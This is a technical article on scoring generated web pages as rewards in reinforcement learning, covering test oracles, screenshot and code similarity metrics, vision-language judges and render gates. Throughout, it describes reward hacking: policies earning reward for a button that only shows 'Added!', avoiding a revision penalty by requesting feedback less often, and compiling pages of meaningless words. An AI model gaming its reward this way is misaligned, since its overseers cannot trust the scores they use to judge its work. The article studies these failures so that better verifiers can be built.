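# Judging web frontend code in reinforcement learning when there is no test oracle

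## What a test oracle is, and why a web page lacks one

Reinforcement learning scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score is called the reward, and the model being trained is called the policy. This method has improved language models that write code a great deal, because much code is easy to score by running it on a few inputs and checking the answers. Frontend code, the HTML, CSS and JavaScript that decide what a web page shows and how it responds, is harder to score. A request for "a shop page with a cart" doesn't specify a right answer, and no single right answer exists. Researchers have therefore built substitutes for the missing check: comparison with a reference image, models that score screenshots, agents that click through the page, and browser tests that a model writes for the specific task.

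To judge a substitute one needs to know what it replaces. Software testers call it a test oracle.

### Oracles and their kinds

A test oracle is any means of determining whether a program's output for a given input is correct. William Howden introduced the term in 1978. He later defined an oracle as an "external mechanism which can be used to check test output for correctness" (quoted by the software tester Michael Bolton on DevelopSense), and allowed it to be a table, a hand calculation, a simulation or an informal statement of requirements. The oracle problem is the difficulty of obtaining an oracle. In their survey *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues regard it as a bottleneck because researchers have made great progress in generating test inputs automatically, but very little of that work helps to decide whether the outputs are correct.

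Elaine Weyuker described this difficulty with the idea of a "non-testable" program. People write such a program to find out an answer, so nobody has the answer beforehand to check the output against. But Weyuker also observed that a tester can often be certain that a result is wrong without knowing the right one. Bolton's example is a cosine of 4.2, which is impossible whatever the angle. Some failures are therefore easy to recognize even when nobody can confirm that a result is correct, and most rewards for web pages rely partly on this asymmetry.

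Barr and colleagues define an oracle as a function from a sequence of test activities to true or false. The activities are stimuli, such as a click on "Add to cart", and observations, such as the number that then appears beside the cart icon. The function may be partial, which means it gives no verdict on some sequences. A probabilistic oracle instead returns a number between 0 and 1. The survey compares real oracles with an ideal one, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer. A real oracle is *sound* if everything it accepts is correct, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is correct. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls it a miss when an unsound oracle lets a fault through, and a false alarm when an incomplete one rejects good work.

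The survey sorts 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by where the oracle's information comes from. The largest group, 317, concerns specified oracles, which use a formal statement of what the program must do. This can be a full mathematical model or a one-line assertion that a cart total is never negative. Another 245 concern derived oracles, which take their standard from another artefact, such as an earlier version of the program, its documentation, another team's independent implementation, or (in metamorphic testing) a relation that must hold between several runs of the program. When a model has to reproduce an existing page, a screenshot of that page is a derived oracle.

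Implicit oracles, with 76 publications, need no knowledge of the particular program. A crash is the standard example. Barr and colleagues write that such faults are "nearly always errors", since a system designed to find crashes may crash as intended. In one study that the survey describes, implicit checks for problems such as faulty navigation and inconsistent links found anomalies and execution failures in 60 percent of web applications. The remaining 56 publications deal with the case where no automatic oracle exists and a person has to check the output. Researchers there try to save the person's time with fewer, shorter or more readable tests.

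### A sorting function and a shop page

An oracle for a function that sorts a list of numbers must check that no number exceeds the one after it, and that the output contains the same numbers as the input, each as often as before. A programmer can write both checks in a few lines, and they give the right verdict for every possible input, whichever sorting algorithm the function uses. A finite set of test lists still cannot prove the function correct for all lists, a limit Bolton insists on for testing in general, but the oracle leaves no doubt about the lists that were tested.

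Almost nothing of this carries over to "build a shop page with a cart", and for reasons that are worth keeping apart.

Many different pages would satisfy the request. The cart can slide in from the side, open as its own page or drop down from an icon, and the button can read "Add to cart" or "Buy". A test that looks for one label will reject working pages that use another, so it is incomplete in the survey's sense. Fixing the design in the request would shrink the problem, but the request would no longer resemble what ordinary people ask for. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) removed technical details from the requests in *WebGen-Bench*, a benchmark for website generation, because they wanted to test models on the instructions of non-experts, where the model must choose how to carry them out.

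Appearance is also part of a web page's correctness, and it comes in degrees. Bolton imagines a calculator that computes 2 + 2 correctly but displays the 4 in white on a white background. That failure is easy to judge, but a cramped layout or a dated colour scheme is harder, because there is no point at which a slightly ugly shop becomes an incorrect one. Lu and colleagues grade appearance from 1 to 5, and when they needed a yes-or-no decision to select training examples, they kept sites with a grade of at least 3. That cut-off is sensible, but it was their choice and didn't follow from the requests.

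A sorting function returns its whole answer at once, but a web page's behaviour shows only after someone acts on it. A shopping cart can look the same in a screenshot even if its event handlers, the pieces of code that run when a user clicks or types, are broken. *WebGen-R1* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for training website generators, notes that unit tests can verify a single-file program, whereas verifying a website means clicking buttons, following routes and checking how the state changes. Two benchmarks suggest that generated pages often look right but don't work properly. *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Code Generation for Complex Interactive Webpages* (2026) tested six models on 103 pages with 871 annotated actions, and reports a pronounced gap between how faithful the pages looked and how correctly they behaved, which image-only benchmarks cannot detect.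 *I-WebGenBench* (2026), with 201 scientific web applications, similarly reports that models reliably produced pages that compiled and looked complete, but struggled to make them respond coherently.

Finally, even a tester who is willing to click needs to know what to click and what should happen. *WebGrader* (Chen, Liu and Zhang, 2026), which builds browser tests to serve as a reward, identifies this information as the missing oracle. A prompt may describe buttons, forms or saved data, but it does not specify the browser actions or the expected states. For example, a customer who asks for a shopping cart has probably not thought about whether adding the same shirt twice should produce two lines or one line with a quantity of 2, or whether the cart should survive a reload. Somebody has to decide before a test can be written, and if the test author is stricter than the customer would have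 been, the test will fail good pages.

Solving one of these difficulties doesn't necessarily solve the others. A reference screenshot deals with the variety of acceptable pages by declaring one of them correct, but it doesn't specify how the page should behave. A list of actions with expected results covers behaviour but can't be used to judge whether the page is pleasant to look at.

Scripts can test some parts of a web page. If a cart holds three shirts at $5 each, with no discount or delivery charge, the total must be $15, and a script can read the total from the DOM, the browser's live tree of page elements. One of Lu and colleagues' sample requests asks for a background in the colour "cornsilk", which a script can check because a browser reports an element's exact colour. People can also write scripted tests for whole sets of requests. *Asuka-Bench* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark,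 FrontendBench, that pairs 148 prompts with tests in Puppeteer, a tool for controlling a browser from a program. But a request for a web page does not come with an oracle that covers the whole page.

### WebGen-Bench

For WebGen-Bench, Lu and colleagues had people supply much of what the requests leave out. Many experiments on rewards have since reported results on this benchmark, including those in *WebGen-Agent* (2025) and WebGrader.

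Forty doctoral students in computer science thought up web applications in twenty categories, which the researchers had drawn from platforms where clients hire freelance developers. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, turned the students' notes into requests of a few sentences each. The researchers set aside 101 requests for testing and, after removing near-duplicates of these, kept 6,667 for training. GPT-4o then drafted test cases for the 101 requests, and two doctoral students reviewed the drafts independently and resolved their disagreements. The final 647 cases, between four and eleven per request, cover every requirement and test nothing else.

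Each case consists of an operation and an expected result. For a site where people advertise their skills, one operation is to search for users by a specific skill, and the expected result is a list of users who have it. The case doesn't specify a button or a position on the page, so it applies to any design. Of the 647 cases, 339 concern functions, 186 the display of data and 122 visual design. Because the rule ties every test to a requirement, a site can pass all its cases and still be broken in ways the request didn't cover.

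A GUI agent, meaning a model that operates an interface by clicking, typing and looking at the result, carries out the operations. The agent is WebVoyager, running on the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-32B-Instruct (a vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text). It has at most 15 interactions with the site, after which it must answer YES, PARTIAL or NO. The benchmark's accuracy is

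accuracy = (number of YES + 0.5 × number of PARTIAL) / number of cases × 100%.

Separately, GPT-4o gives the site's appearance the grade from 1 to 5, on the basis of screenshots.

The agent is itself a fallible oracle, and Lu and colleagues checked it against human testers. Three people tested the sites that three models had built, with a fourth to resolve disagreements, and the agent's verdicts matched theirs in 86.1 to 94.4 percent of cases, depending on the model. That agreement is good, but less impressive than it sounds, because most of the sites failed most of their tests. Answering NO every time would have matched the human verdict in 58 to 70 percent of cases. The totals agree more closely than the individual verdicts. For DeepSeek-R1, the model with the worst match, the agent put the model's accuracy at 27.8 percent and the human testers put it at 30.1 percent.

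That 27.8 percent was also the best score of any general-purpose model in the original study. Chen and colleagues have since trained a model of only 8 billion parameters to a functional success rate of 52.01 percent on the same benchmark. On Vals AI's *vibe code*, a different test of web-application building, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 83.52 percent, although no model tested there consistently builds applications that pass every test.

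### From reward to training

Human testers are too slow to stand in for the missing oracle during training. Lu and colleagues estimate that a person needs at least a minute per test case, or 10.8 hours for one pass through the benchmark. Training the WebGrader policy took 12,124 verdicts on whether an interaction worked, which would take about 200 hours at that pace. The reward therefore has to come from an automatic verifier, meaning the whole procedure that turns a generated page into a verdict or score, and the verifier's mistakes become errors in the reward.

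How they enter depends on the training algorithm. Both WebGrader and WebGen-R1 use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For one request, the current policy generates a group of *G* pages. The verifier gives each page *i* a reward *R*ᵢ. The algorithm then computes each page's advantage, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, divided by the group's spread:

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean(*R*₁, …, *R*_G)) / (std(*R*₁, …, *R*_G) + ε)

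Here std is the standard deviation, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The update makes the code of pages with a positive advantage more likely and the code of pages with a negative advantage less likely. Clipping limits how much one batch can change these probabilities. The loop then repeats with new pages from the updated policy. Jiang and colleagues chose GRPO because website rewards are volatile, and comparing pages within a group makes the training signal more stable. One small syntax error can stop a page from rendering and reduce its reward from high to zero.

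Suppose the policy has written four shop pages, and page D has a button that displays "Added!" without adding anything to the cart. A correct verifier gives D the lowest reward, but one that treats the message as proof that the item was added gives D the highest.

| Page | Correct reward | Advantage | Reward with the error | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, cart works, good layout | 4 | +1.41 | 4 | +0.30 |
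| B, cart works, plain | 3 | 0 | 3 | −0.90 |
| C, cart works, plain | 3 | 0 | 3 | −0.90 |
| D, button does nothing | 2 | −1.41 | 5 | +1.51 |

One wrong verdict changes all four advantages. Training now reinforces the dead button more strongly than anything else in the group and pushes the policy away from two working carts. The example is invented, but the mistake is realistic enough that Chen and colleagues gave their verifier a special rule against accepting a success message in place of the requested interaction.

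Under this formula, a verifier's errors matter only if they differ between pages in the same group. If the verifier scores every page one point too high, the average also rises by one point and the advantages don't change. But even very small differences can matter, because dividing by the spread removes the scale. If three pages score 3.0 and a fourth scores 3.1, the fourth has an advantage of +1.73, larger than any in the table. When four pages are equally good, a tenth of a point of noise in the verifier is therefore enough to make training favor one of them.

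That kind of noise pushes the policy in a different direction each time, so it should largely cancel over many groups, though it slows learning. A consistent error builds up instead. If "Added!" earns a high reward whenever it appears, every group that contains such a page pushes the policy toward producing more of them. In a benchmark, the same error would only make a score wrong, but in training the model learns to produce the pages that are wrongly rewarded. Reward hacking means gaining reward by exploiting errors in how it is computed, without doing the task better. The model doesn't have to intend this, because the update reinforces whatever scored well, regardless of why.

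## Comparing the page with a reference image

Some tasks provide a partial oracle. In screenshot-to-code generation, the policy receives a picture of an existing page and has to write code that reproduces it. A browser renders the code, and the verifier compares the result with the original picture. The picture defines the correct design, but the verifier can't use it to judge anything outside the picture. Generated pages also almost never match the reference exactly, so someone has to decide how much to penalize each kind of difference.

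### Pixels

The most direct method is to subtract one image from the other. *Figma2Code* (2026), a benchmark for turning design files into code, defines the mean absolute error as

MAE = (1/*N*) Σᵢ |*I*ᵢ − *Î*ᵢ|

where *I*ᵢ and *Î*ᵢ are the values of pixel *i* in the two images and *N* is the number of pixels. The inputs are two images of equal size, and the result is zero if they are identical. Every pixel counts the same, so a small but important fault costs almost nothing. Suppose the shop page shows a price of $75 instead of $15. In a screenshot of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a digit 10 pixels wide and 16 high covers less than 0.01 percent of the image.

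Harmless differences can make a pixel score much worse. If the header is 20 pixels too tall, everything below it moves down, and the formula compares lines of text with the gaps between them. *Sketch2code* (2019), an early system for generating websites from hand-drawn mockups, reports pixel scores only for comparison with other research and does not interpret them, because differences that a person would consider benign skewed the results so widely.

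The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and structure instead of raw values, has the same weakness. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) tested a multi-scale version of it on a collection of human judgments about whether two images look different. Shifting the images by one pixel lowered its score by almost 12 points, and shifting them by two lowered it by 18.

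Figma2Code still uses pixel error, and cites earlier work in which it correlated strongly with human preferences. The two findings are probably compatible, because a very low error means the page is nearly right, while a high error can come from either a bad page or a good page whose header is too tall. Pixel error is therefore least informative as a reward when the policy is still far from the target.

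### Code and text

A verifier can also compare the generated page's code, instead of its image, with the original's. *MLLM-Based UI2Code Automation Guided by UI Layout Information* (2025) uses BLEU, a machine-translation score that measures how many short word sequences two texts share and penalizes output that is much too short. *ComUICoder* (2026) uses a variant called Tree BLEU, the share of small branches in the reference page's DOM that also appear in the generated page's DOM.

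Neither score depends on what the page looks like. Two developers can use different tags and nesting to lay out the same row of products, and their code will look dissimilar although the pages look the same. One wrong value in a style rule can also push the whole row off the screen while nearly all the code still matches.

Real websites make the comparison harder. *WebRenderBench* (Lai, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) collected 45,100 company home pages, whose code contains machine-generated class names and irrelevant tags. Fine-tuning the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B to imitate such code made it worse, and on the simplest pages its score for placing elements correctly fell from 13.1 to 6.1 percent. Reinforcement learning with a reward for overlap between the generated code and the reference code raised that score to 20.9 percent, so code similarity has some value even when the reference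 is messy. A reward for layout and style raised it to 33.6 percent.

### Image encoders

Many researchers compare images with an encoder, a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers called a vector. The verifier encodes both screenshots and returns the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Examples of encoders include CLIP, which was trained on images paired with captions, and the DINO encoders, which were trained on images alone.

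These networks learned to produce nearly the same vector when an image shifts or changes size. This helps them recognize objects anywhere in a photograph, but on a web page the policy also has to get positions right. An encoder penalizes the harmless 20-pixel shift only slightly, as it should, but it also penalizes a misplaced button only slightly. *Visual-ERM* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows a chart whose DINO similarity to the original exceeds 0.99 although its colour bar, bubble positions and vertical axis are all wrong. CLIP is coarser still, because it learned to match images with captions, and a caption such as "an online shop" fits a careful copy and a careless one equally well. Figma2Code uses DINOv2 for this reason.

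The effect is large on whole benchmarks. *UI2Code^N* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on Design2Code, a set of 484 real web pages. Qwen2.5-VL-72B and GPT-5 had close average CLIP similarities, 77.8 and 81.6, but a vision-language model that compared the same pages with their references rated 41.9 percent of Qwen's pages as good copies and 89.7 percent of GPT-5's. DINOv3 separated the two models better than CLIP did, at 74.4 and 87.7. People also react to faults that barely affect CLIP scores. In *DOne* (2026), 20 developers and designers compared generated copies of 50 real pages. They gave markedly low ratings to a system with a reasonable CLIP score because they penalized local visual flaws heavily.

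Training with CLIP can still work. In *VisRefiner*, Deng, Yao and Zhang (2026) show the policy its own draft beside the target and ask for a revision. An improved revision earns 1 point plus (*s*′ − *s*)/(1 − *s*), the fraction of the remaining gap it closed, where *s* and *s*′ are the CLIP similarities of the draft and the revision to the target. Invalid code loses a point. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 88.6 on five measures of Design2Code pages, compared with 85.4 for the model it started from. Revising its drafts raised its average to 89.3.

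That is evidence against rejecting CLIP outright, but it is weak. Reinforcement learning on 400 screenshots followed supervised training on about 20,000 examples, so the total gain doesn't show how much the reward contributed. CLIP similarity is also one of the five measures. The formula doesn't fix CLIP's insensitivity either. All revisions in a group start from the same draft, so the formula ranks the improved ones exactly as plain CLIP similarity would.

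### Layout and style

Lai and colleagues compare the visible elements of the two pages rather than their pixels or source code. A browser renders both pages, and a script reads each visible element's position and appearance from the DOM. The script then pairs elements across the pages. It pairs elements with text if their texts are more than 80 percent similar, using position and size to break ties, and it pairs elements without text by position and size alone. After pairing, it computes three scores.

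The layout score (RDA) is zero for a pair whose elements lie in different parts of the page. Otherwise it is

100 · *w* · (1 − |Δ*x*| / (*W*/2)) · (1 − |Δ*y*| / (*H*/2))

where Δ*x* and Δ*y* are the distances between the two left edges and the two top edges, *W* and *H* are the window's width and height, and *w* is a weight that shrinks for repeated elements such as list items. In a window of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a button that sits 96 pixels too far right and 54 too low keeps 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, of its marks. The grouping score (GDA) counts how many elements line up with a given one, and awards marks only if the count equals the target's. The style score (SDA) compares attributes such as colours, font size and the rounding of corners. The reward is 0.6 RDA + 0.2 GDA + 0.2 SDA.

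This detects the misplaced button and measures how far it has moved. But RDA uses only an element's top and left edges, so a text box that starts in the right place but is far too wide can still get full marks. None of the scores compares the contents of images, so the wrong product photo in a frame of the right size doesn't lower any of them.

The gain was large on the simplest pages, but on pages one step more complex the 7B model's layout score rose only from 7.0 to 9.0 percent. These results also come from the same measure that served as the reward. On a separate test, in which another model answers questions about the generated page, the score rose from 75.9 to 76.5 percent for the 7B model and from 72.4 to 75.0 for a 3B model. CLIP scores again differed little. On the less complex pages, the 3B model trained on layout and style scored 72.35 and the one trained on code overlap scored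 72.33, although on the simplest pages the first had twice the second's layout score.

### A reward model that lists faults

A similarity score of 0.99 doesn't show what is wrong or which code caused it. *IR4RL* (2026) narrows down the cause in SVG and TikZ drawings by rendering the unfinished drawing after successive commands and rewarding each change in similarity. Liu and colleagues instead trained a model, Visual-ERM, to describe the faults it finds.

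They started from charts, tables and vector drawings whose code they had, and made flawed copies in two ways. Strong models inserted chosen kinds of error into the code, and a weaker model tried to reproduce the images and made mistakes of its own. GPT-5-mini then compared each copy with its original and recorded every difference with a type, a location and a severity from 1 (minor) to 3 (critical). On about 340,000 such pairs Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model of 8 billion parameters, to produce the lists itself. The reward for a rendered image adds up the severities of its faults to a total *S*:

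*r* = 1 + clip(1 − *S*/*S*ₘₐₓ, 0, 1)

Here *S*ₘₐₓ is the largest total in the batch for that kind of task, and clip keeps the second term between 0 and 1. The first 1 is a bonus for rendering at all.

Liu and colleagues then trained policies with this reward and with older ones. On charts, the text-based and DINO-based rewards rose quickly and levelled off, while the Visual-ERM reward kept rising. They interpret the plateaus as reward hacking. The curves alone can't establish that, since a reward also levels off once a policy has learned what it can. The benchmark scores after training are better evidence:

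| Reward used in training | Charts | Tables | Vector drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 69.6 | 76.8 | 87.9 |
| TEDS (compares table code) | – | 74.8 | – |
| DINO similarity | 76.1 | 65.3 | 86.3 |
| Visual-ERM | 78.0 | 79.5 | 91.6 |

Each column uses its own benchmark, and the drawings column starts from a different model, so only comparisons within a column make sense. The DINO reward improved charts by 6.5 points, so encoder rewards can sometimes yield better output. On tables, where almost everything depends on exact text and alignment, it lowered the score by 11.5 points. On drawings, it brought the image's features slightly closer to the target (CLIP similarity rose from 92.5 to 92.7) but moved the image itself further away (SSIM fell from 81.1 to 76.9). With TEDS as the reward, the training reward rose steadily, but on one table benchmark the TEDS score rose only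 from 78.9 to 79.2, and another measure of text errors worsened from 23.2 to 31.6.

None of these tests used web pages. Liu and colleagues argue that the method should extend to them because copies of interfaces have the same basic kinds of fault, in layout, colour and structure. Their ablation gives some reason for doubt. It measured reward models by F1, which combines the share of reported faults that are real with the share of real faults reported. A model trained only on charts scored 40.1 on charts but 17.2 on tables, where the version trained on all three kinds of image scored 56.4. If training on charts helps so little with tables, the existing model would probably need training on web pages before its lists of faults could serve as a reward there. The training method seems easier to transfer than the model, since Deng and colleagues already produce flawed web pages by rule, by shifting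 margins, changing colours and removing buttons, although they use them to train the policy itself.

### Ranking the candidates

Yang and colleagues do work with web pages. Their judge is GLM-4.5V, a general vision-language model, and their main change is to what they ask of it. When such a model rates a single page from 0 to 100, the number is noisy and depends on the wording of the prompt, and GRPO can magnify small errors of this kind. Relative Visual Policy Optimization (RVPO) uses only the outcomes of comparisons between candidates for the same target:

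1. The policy writes a group of candidates, 16 in the main training run, and a browser renders them. Any candidate that fails to render gets a reward of −1.
2. If the task is to polish an earlier draft, the judge compares each candidate with that draft. A candidate that looks less like the target than the draft did gets 0 and drops out.
3. The judge looks at the target together with two remaining candidates and gives both a score, *S*ᵢ and *S*ⱼ. After all pairs have met, each candidate receives 1 point, plus 1 for every win and ½ for every tie: *r*ᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ (**1**[*S*ᵢ > *S*ⱼ] + ½ · **1**[*S*ᵢ = *S*ⱼ]).
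4. GRPO converts these rewards into advantages and updates the policy.

Suppose a judge compares four shop pages, A, B, C and D. D fails to render, A beats B and C, and B and C tie. The rewards are 3, 1.5, 1.5 and −1, and the advantages are +1.22, +0.17, +0.17 and −1.57. The rewards depend only on the order, so a page that is barely better than its rival gets the same reward as one that is far better. Ranking also can't remove a judge's consistent preference, such as one for darker pages, because it affects every comparison.

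The method therefore needs a judge that compares pages accurately. Before fine-tuning, GLM-4.5V agreed with people on 62 of 100 test cases. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 8,500 comparisons labelled by Gemini-2.5-Pro, and agreement rose to 94 percent. A group of 16 pages produces up to 120 pairs, but comparing them took only 2.2 percent of the training time, because generating and rendering the pages is much slower.

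To isolate the effect of the reward, several runs started from the same fine-tuned model and differed only in how they scored the pages. For writing a page from a screenshot, the CLIP reward left the model worse than before reinforcement learning, both on Design2Code and on Flame-React-Eval, a set of 80 designs. Absolute scores from a vision-language model improved it moderately, and RVPO improved it more. For polishing drafts, absolute scores helped a little on synthetic pages but didn't consistently beat the starting model on real ones, while RVPO gave the best results on both.

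The full training run with RVPO had these effects:

| Benchmark | Before RVPO | After RVPO |
|---|---|---|
| Design2Code, good copies | 79.3% | 88.6% |
| Flame-React-Eval, good copies | 85.0% | 95.0% |
| Polishing synthetic pages, drafts improved | 89% | 94% |
| Polishing real pages, drafts improved | 76% | 80% |

Vision-language models also graded these results, which may favour rewards from similar models over CLIP. The overlap is closest for polishing, where Gemini-2.5-Pro both labelled the judge's training data and graded the benchmark. On 80 difficult pages, two human annotators preferred the finished model's copy in 56.3 percent of cases and GPT-5's in 27.5 percent. But this comparison was between finished models, so it doesn't show how much of the lead came from RVPO.

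### What a still image cannot show

A policy can match a screenshot by placing every element at exact coordinates, but the layout may then break in a narrower window. Yang and colleagues checked for this shortcut and found that the share of elements with absolute positions fell from 0.7 percent before reinforcement learning to 0.5 percent after. They had to inspect the code because the screenshots would have looked the same either way.

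A still image also cannot show whether anything on the page works. *LongWebBench* (2026), a benchmark of long web pages, tells its visual judge to ignore hover effects, animation and all interactive behaviour, so that comparison does not penalise a broken "Add to cart" button.

Comparing the page with reference images of several states of a site, instead of just one, helps somewhat. *WebVibe* (2026) does this and gives a visual score of zero to any state that the generated page never reaches, so a menu that won't open lowers the reward even if the first screenshot is perfect. Visual similarity makes up only half of the reward for a page that renders. The other half is the fraction of navigation and widget checks that the page passes in a browser.

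## Scoring screenshots with a vision-language model

Most people who ask for a web page have no finished design to compare the result with. A verifier can still render the generated page, show a vision-language model the screenshots and the request, and use the model's grade as the reward. Any design that suits the request can then score well, but the model's preferences and the wording of its prompt determine what counts as good.

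WebGen-R1 (Jiang et al.) uses a fairly typical prompt with four criteria: whether the page renders without visual errors, whether its content fits the request, whether the layout is balanced, and whether the design looks modern and attractive. A blank page gets 0, an average page 3 and a flawless one 5. The model must also judge whether elements such as search bars are "logically placed and functional", but a screenshot can't show whether a search bar works.

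Researchers differ on whether the judge should see the code as well as the screenshot. *ReLook* (Li, Zhang et al., 2025) includes the code, so its judge could in principle notice a button that no code responds to. *BoT-GRPO* (Yang, Xiao et al., 2026), which trains models to write React pages, withholds the code from the screenshot judge because reading it could bias the judge's opinion of the screenshot. A separate call to the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judges the code.

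### ReLook

ReLook trains a model to write a page, receive criticism and revise. Li and colleagues published it at the ACL conference in July 2026.

The policy first writes a short plan and the page's code, and may then trigger feedback. If it does, a browser renders the page in a sandbox without network access. Fonts and images come from local copies, and animations use fixed random seeds, so the same code should always produce the same screenshots. The browser takes three full-page screenshots, one after loading and the others one and two seconds later. A frozen vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, receives the request, the code and the three screenshots in a single call, and returns a score and written suggestions. The policy can then revise the page, for up to three rounds.

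Three screenshots can show that an animation moves or that content replaces a loading message, but not anything that depends on a click, because no one clicks on the page.

The reward is the product of a visual score and a length factor:

*R* = *V* · *L*

*V* is the average of the critic's scores over the rounds, on a scale from 0 to 1, and it is 0 if any required screenshot is invalid. *L* discourages endless repetition by reducing the reward for long outputs. It is 1 for outputs below 12,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model produces), falls linearly to 0 at 14,000, and stays at 0 above that. An output of 13,000 tokens therefore keeps half its reward.

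Even with good advice, some revisions scored lower than the version before. Li and colleagues first subtracted reward when this happened, but the policy learned to request feedback less often, which avoided the penalty without improving any revision. They replaced the penalty with a rule they call Forced Optimization, which keeps a revision only if it scores strictly higher than the best version so far. Otherwise the system discards it and samples another, up to ten times. If all ten fail, the system stops revising and keeps the best version.

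This rule guarantees that the critic's score rises with every accepted revision, but not that the page improves. It accepts any increase, however small, and never scores a page a second time. If the original and ten revisions were equally good and their scores differed only by random noise, at least one revision would score higher than the original 10 times out of 11.

Li and colleagues trained two models on 3,000 tasks and tested them on three benchmarks, averaging the results over three runs. On ArtifactsBench-Lite, which has 300 tasks, Gemini-2.5-Pro scores screenshots from 0 to 100. FullStack-Bench-Html uses unit tests, and Web-Bench runs end-to-end tests on projects that a model builds in 20 successive steps.

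| Model | ArtifactsBench-Lite | FullStack-Bench-Html | Web-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 21.59 | 65.00 | 3.00 |
| with screenshot reward, no revising | 24.89 | 63.25 | 3.48 |
| with ReLook, no critic at test time | 25.44 | 67.50 | 4.20 |
| with ReLook and critic | 27.88 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 21.04 | 57.50 | 2.50 |
| with screenshot reward, no revising | 21.67 | 61.75 | 2.75 |
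| with ReLook, no critic at test time | 22.32 | 63.75 | 2.90 |
| with ReLook and critic | 23.08 | – | – |

Both models improved but remain well behind GPT-4o, which scored 33.25 on the first benchmark. The second column is more informative about behaviour. Rewarding screenshots alone made Qwen's pages look better but pass slightly fewer unit tests. Llama's pages hardly changed in appearance, but their pass rate rose by more than four points. A visual reward can evidently help a model write working code, but it doesn't do so reliably.

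Five annotators also ran the pages for 100 tasks themselves. The majority favoured ReLook's page over the original Qwen model's on 50 tasks, the original model's on 20 and neither on 30.

The ablation adds the parts one at a time on ArtifactsBench-Lite. The visual reward raises Qwen's score from 21.59 to 24.89, zero reward for invalid renders raises it to 25.84, and Forced Optimization raises it to 27.88. The critic was still giving advice at test time for that last score, and the same model scores only 25.44 without it. Part of the last gain may therefore come from the advice rather than from Forced Optimization. Requests also took longer with the critic, averaging 123 seconds compared with 18 without it.

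### The render gate

ReLook uses a render gate, which gives zero reward to a page that fails to build or display and so has no valid screenshot. Without a gate, a judge that sees the code might reward code that looks plausible but never runs. The share of valid renders rose from about 40 to about 80 percent during ReLook's training. Li and colleagues credit both the gate and a line in the prompt that asks for code a browser can execute, but these figures don't show how much each contributed.

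A gate discards information, because a page that fails over one missing bracket gets the same zero as gibberish. If every page in a group fails, the rewards are all equal, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. With eight pages per request, each with a 40 percent chance of rendering, all eight would fail in only 1.7 percent of groups if failures were independent. But failures probably cluster on difficult requests, where the policy most needs to improve.

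The gate also needs a careful definition of "display". Yang, Xiao and colleagues trained one model with a reward from only two automatic checks, a compiler and a linter (a program that flags suspicious code). The share of its pages that compiled rose to about 74 percent, but their visual quality stagnated. For a crop rotation planner, the model wrote a heading, two labelled inputs and then a run of meaningless words. The code compiled, but the screen stayed blank. Adding the judge that reads the code removed this behaviour. The gate in *WebVibe* addresses the problem by requiring that the code is complete, that React can start the page without a runtime error, and that something visible appears.

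Most failures may occur before a browser opens. Of 3,200 pages that Chen and colleagues sampled during training, 263 failed to build, and only nine others built but failed to render. A verifier can therefore save money by building each page first and calling the judge only if the build succeeds.

The rendering gate matters less as the policy improves, because a rule that every page in a group passes has no effect on the advantages. *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 existing models on WebGen-Bench. At most 2.9 percent of any model's sites failed to launch, but the best model's accuracy was only 59.3 percent. Rendering is nearly solved for models like these, so a gate can contribute little more.

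### WebGen-R1

Jiang and colleagues reduce the number of failures by taking the most fragile parts of a project out of the policy's hands. Their verifier has four stages:

1. **Template.** Every site starts from the same React project, which already contains the build settings, the entry point and a skeleton for moving between pages. The policy supplies the pages, components and styles.
2. **Static checks.** A script inspects the project without running it. It looks for the required files and commands, valid entries in the file that lists the project's dependencies, and components that other files can import. A violation gives zero reward and ends the process.
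3. **Build and render.** The system installs the dependencies, builds the site and serves it locally. A browser opens its pages and saves screenshots and error logs. A failed build also gives zero.
4. **Grade.** GPT-4o reads the request and the screenshots and returns a grade from 0 to 5.

For a site that gets this far, the reward is

*R* = *s*_vis + 0.1 · *s*_func + 0.1 · *s*_cot

where *s*_vis is GPT-4o's grade, *s*_func is 1 if the logs contain no errors and 0 otherwise, and *s*_cot is 1 if the policy puts its reasoning inside the required tags. Up to 5 of the 5.2 possible points thus depend on the screenshots. Jiang and colleagues settled on 0.1 for both small terms after trying other weights.

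The policy started as Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned on 600 sites written by GPT-4.1. Reinforcement learning then ran for 400 steps, with 16 sites generated per request. In tests on WebGen-Bench, a GUI agent measured functional success and GPT-4o graded appearance.

| Training | Valid renders | Functional success | Appearance (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.56% | 1.59% | 2.73 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 30.69% | 20.08% | 3.24 |
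| Reinforcement learning only | 26.82% | 18.23% | 3.06 |
| Both | 95.89% | 29.21% | 3.94 |

The finished model nearly matches the functional success of DeepSeek-R1 (30.25 percent), which has almost a hundred times as many parameters. Supervised fine-tuning, which trained the policy to imitate GPT-4.1, produced two thirds of the functional gain. Reinforcement learning added the remaining nine points and nearly all of the improvement in rendering.

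It isn't clear how many of those nine points came from the screenshot grade. A site that doesn't render can't work, so the gate alone could have produced some of them, and no run used the gate without the grade. The rendering rates also need some caution because they apparently leave some sites out. Neither 30.56 nor 95.89 percent of the benchmark's 101 requests is a whole number.

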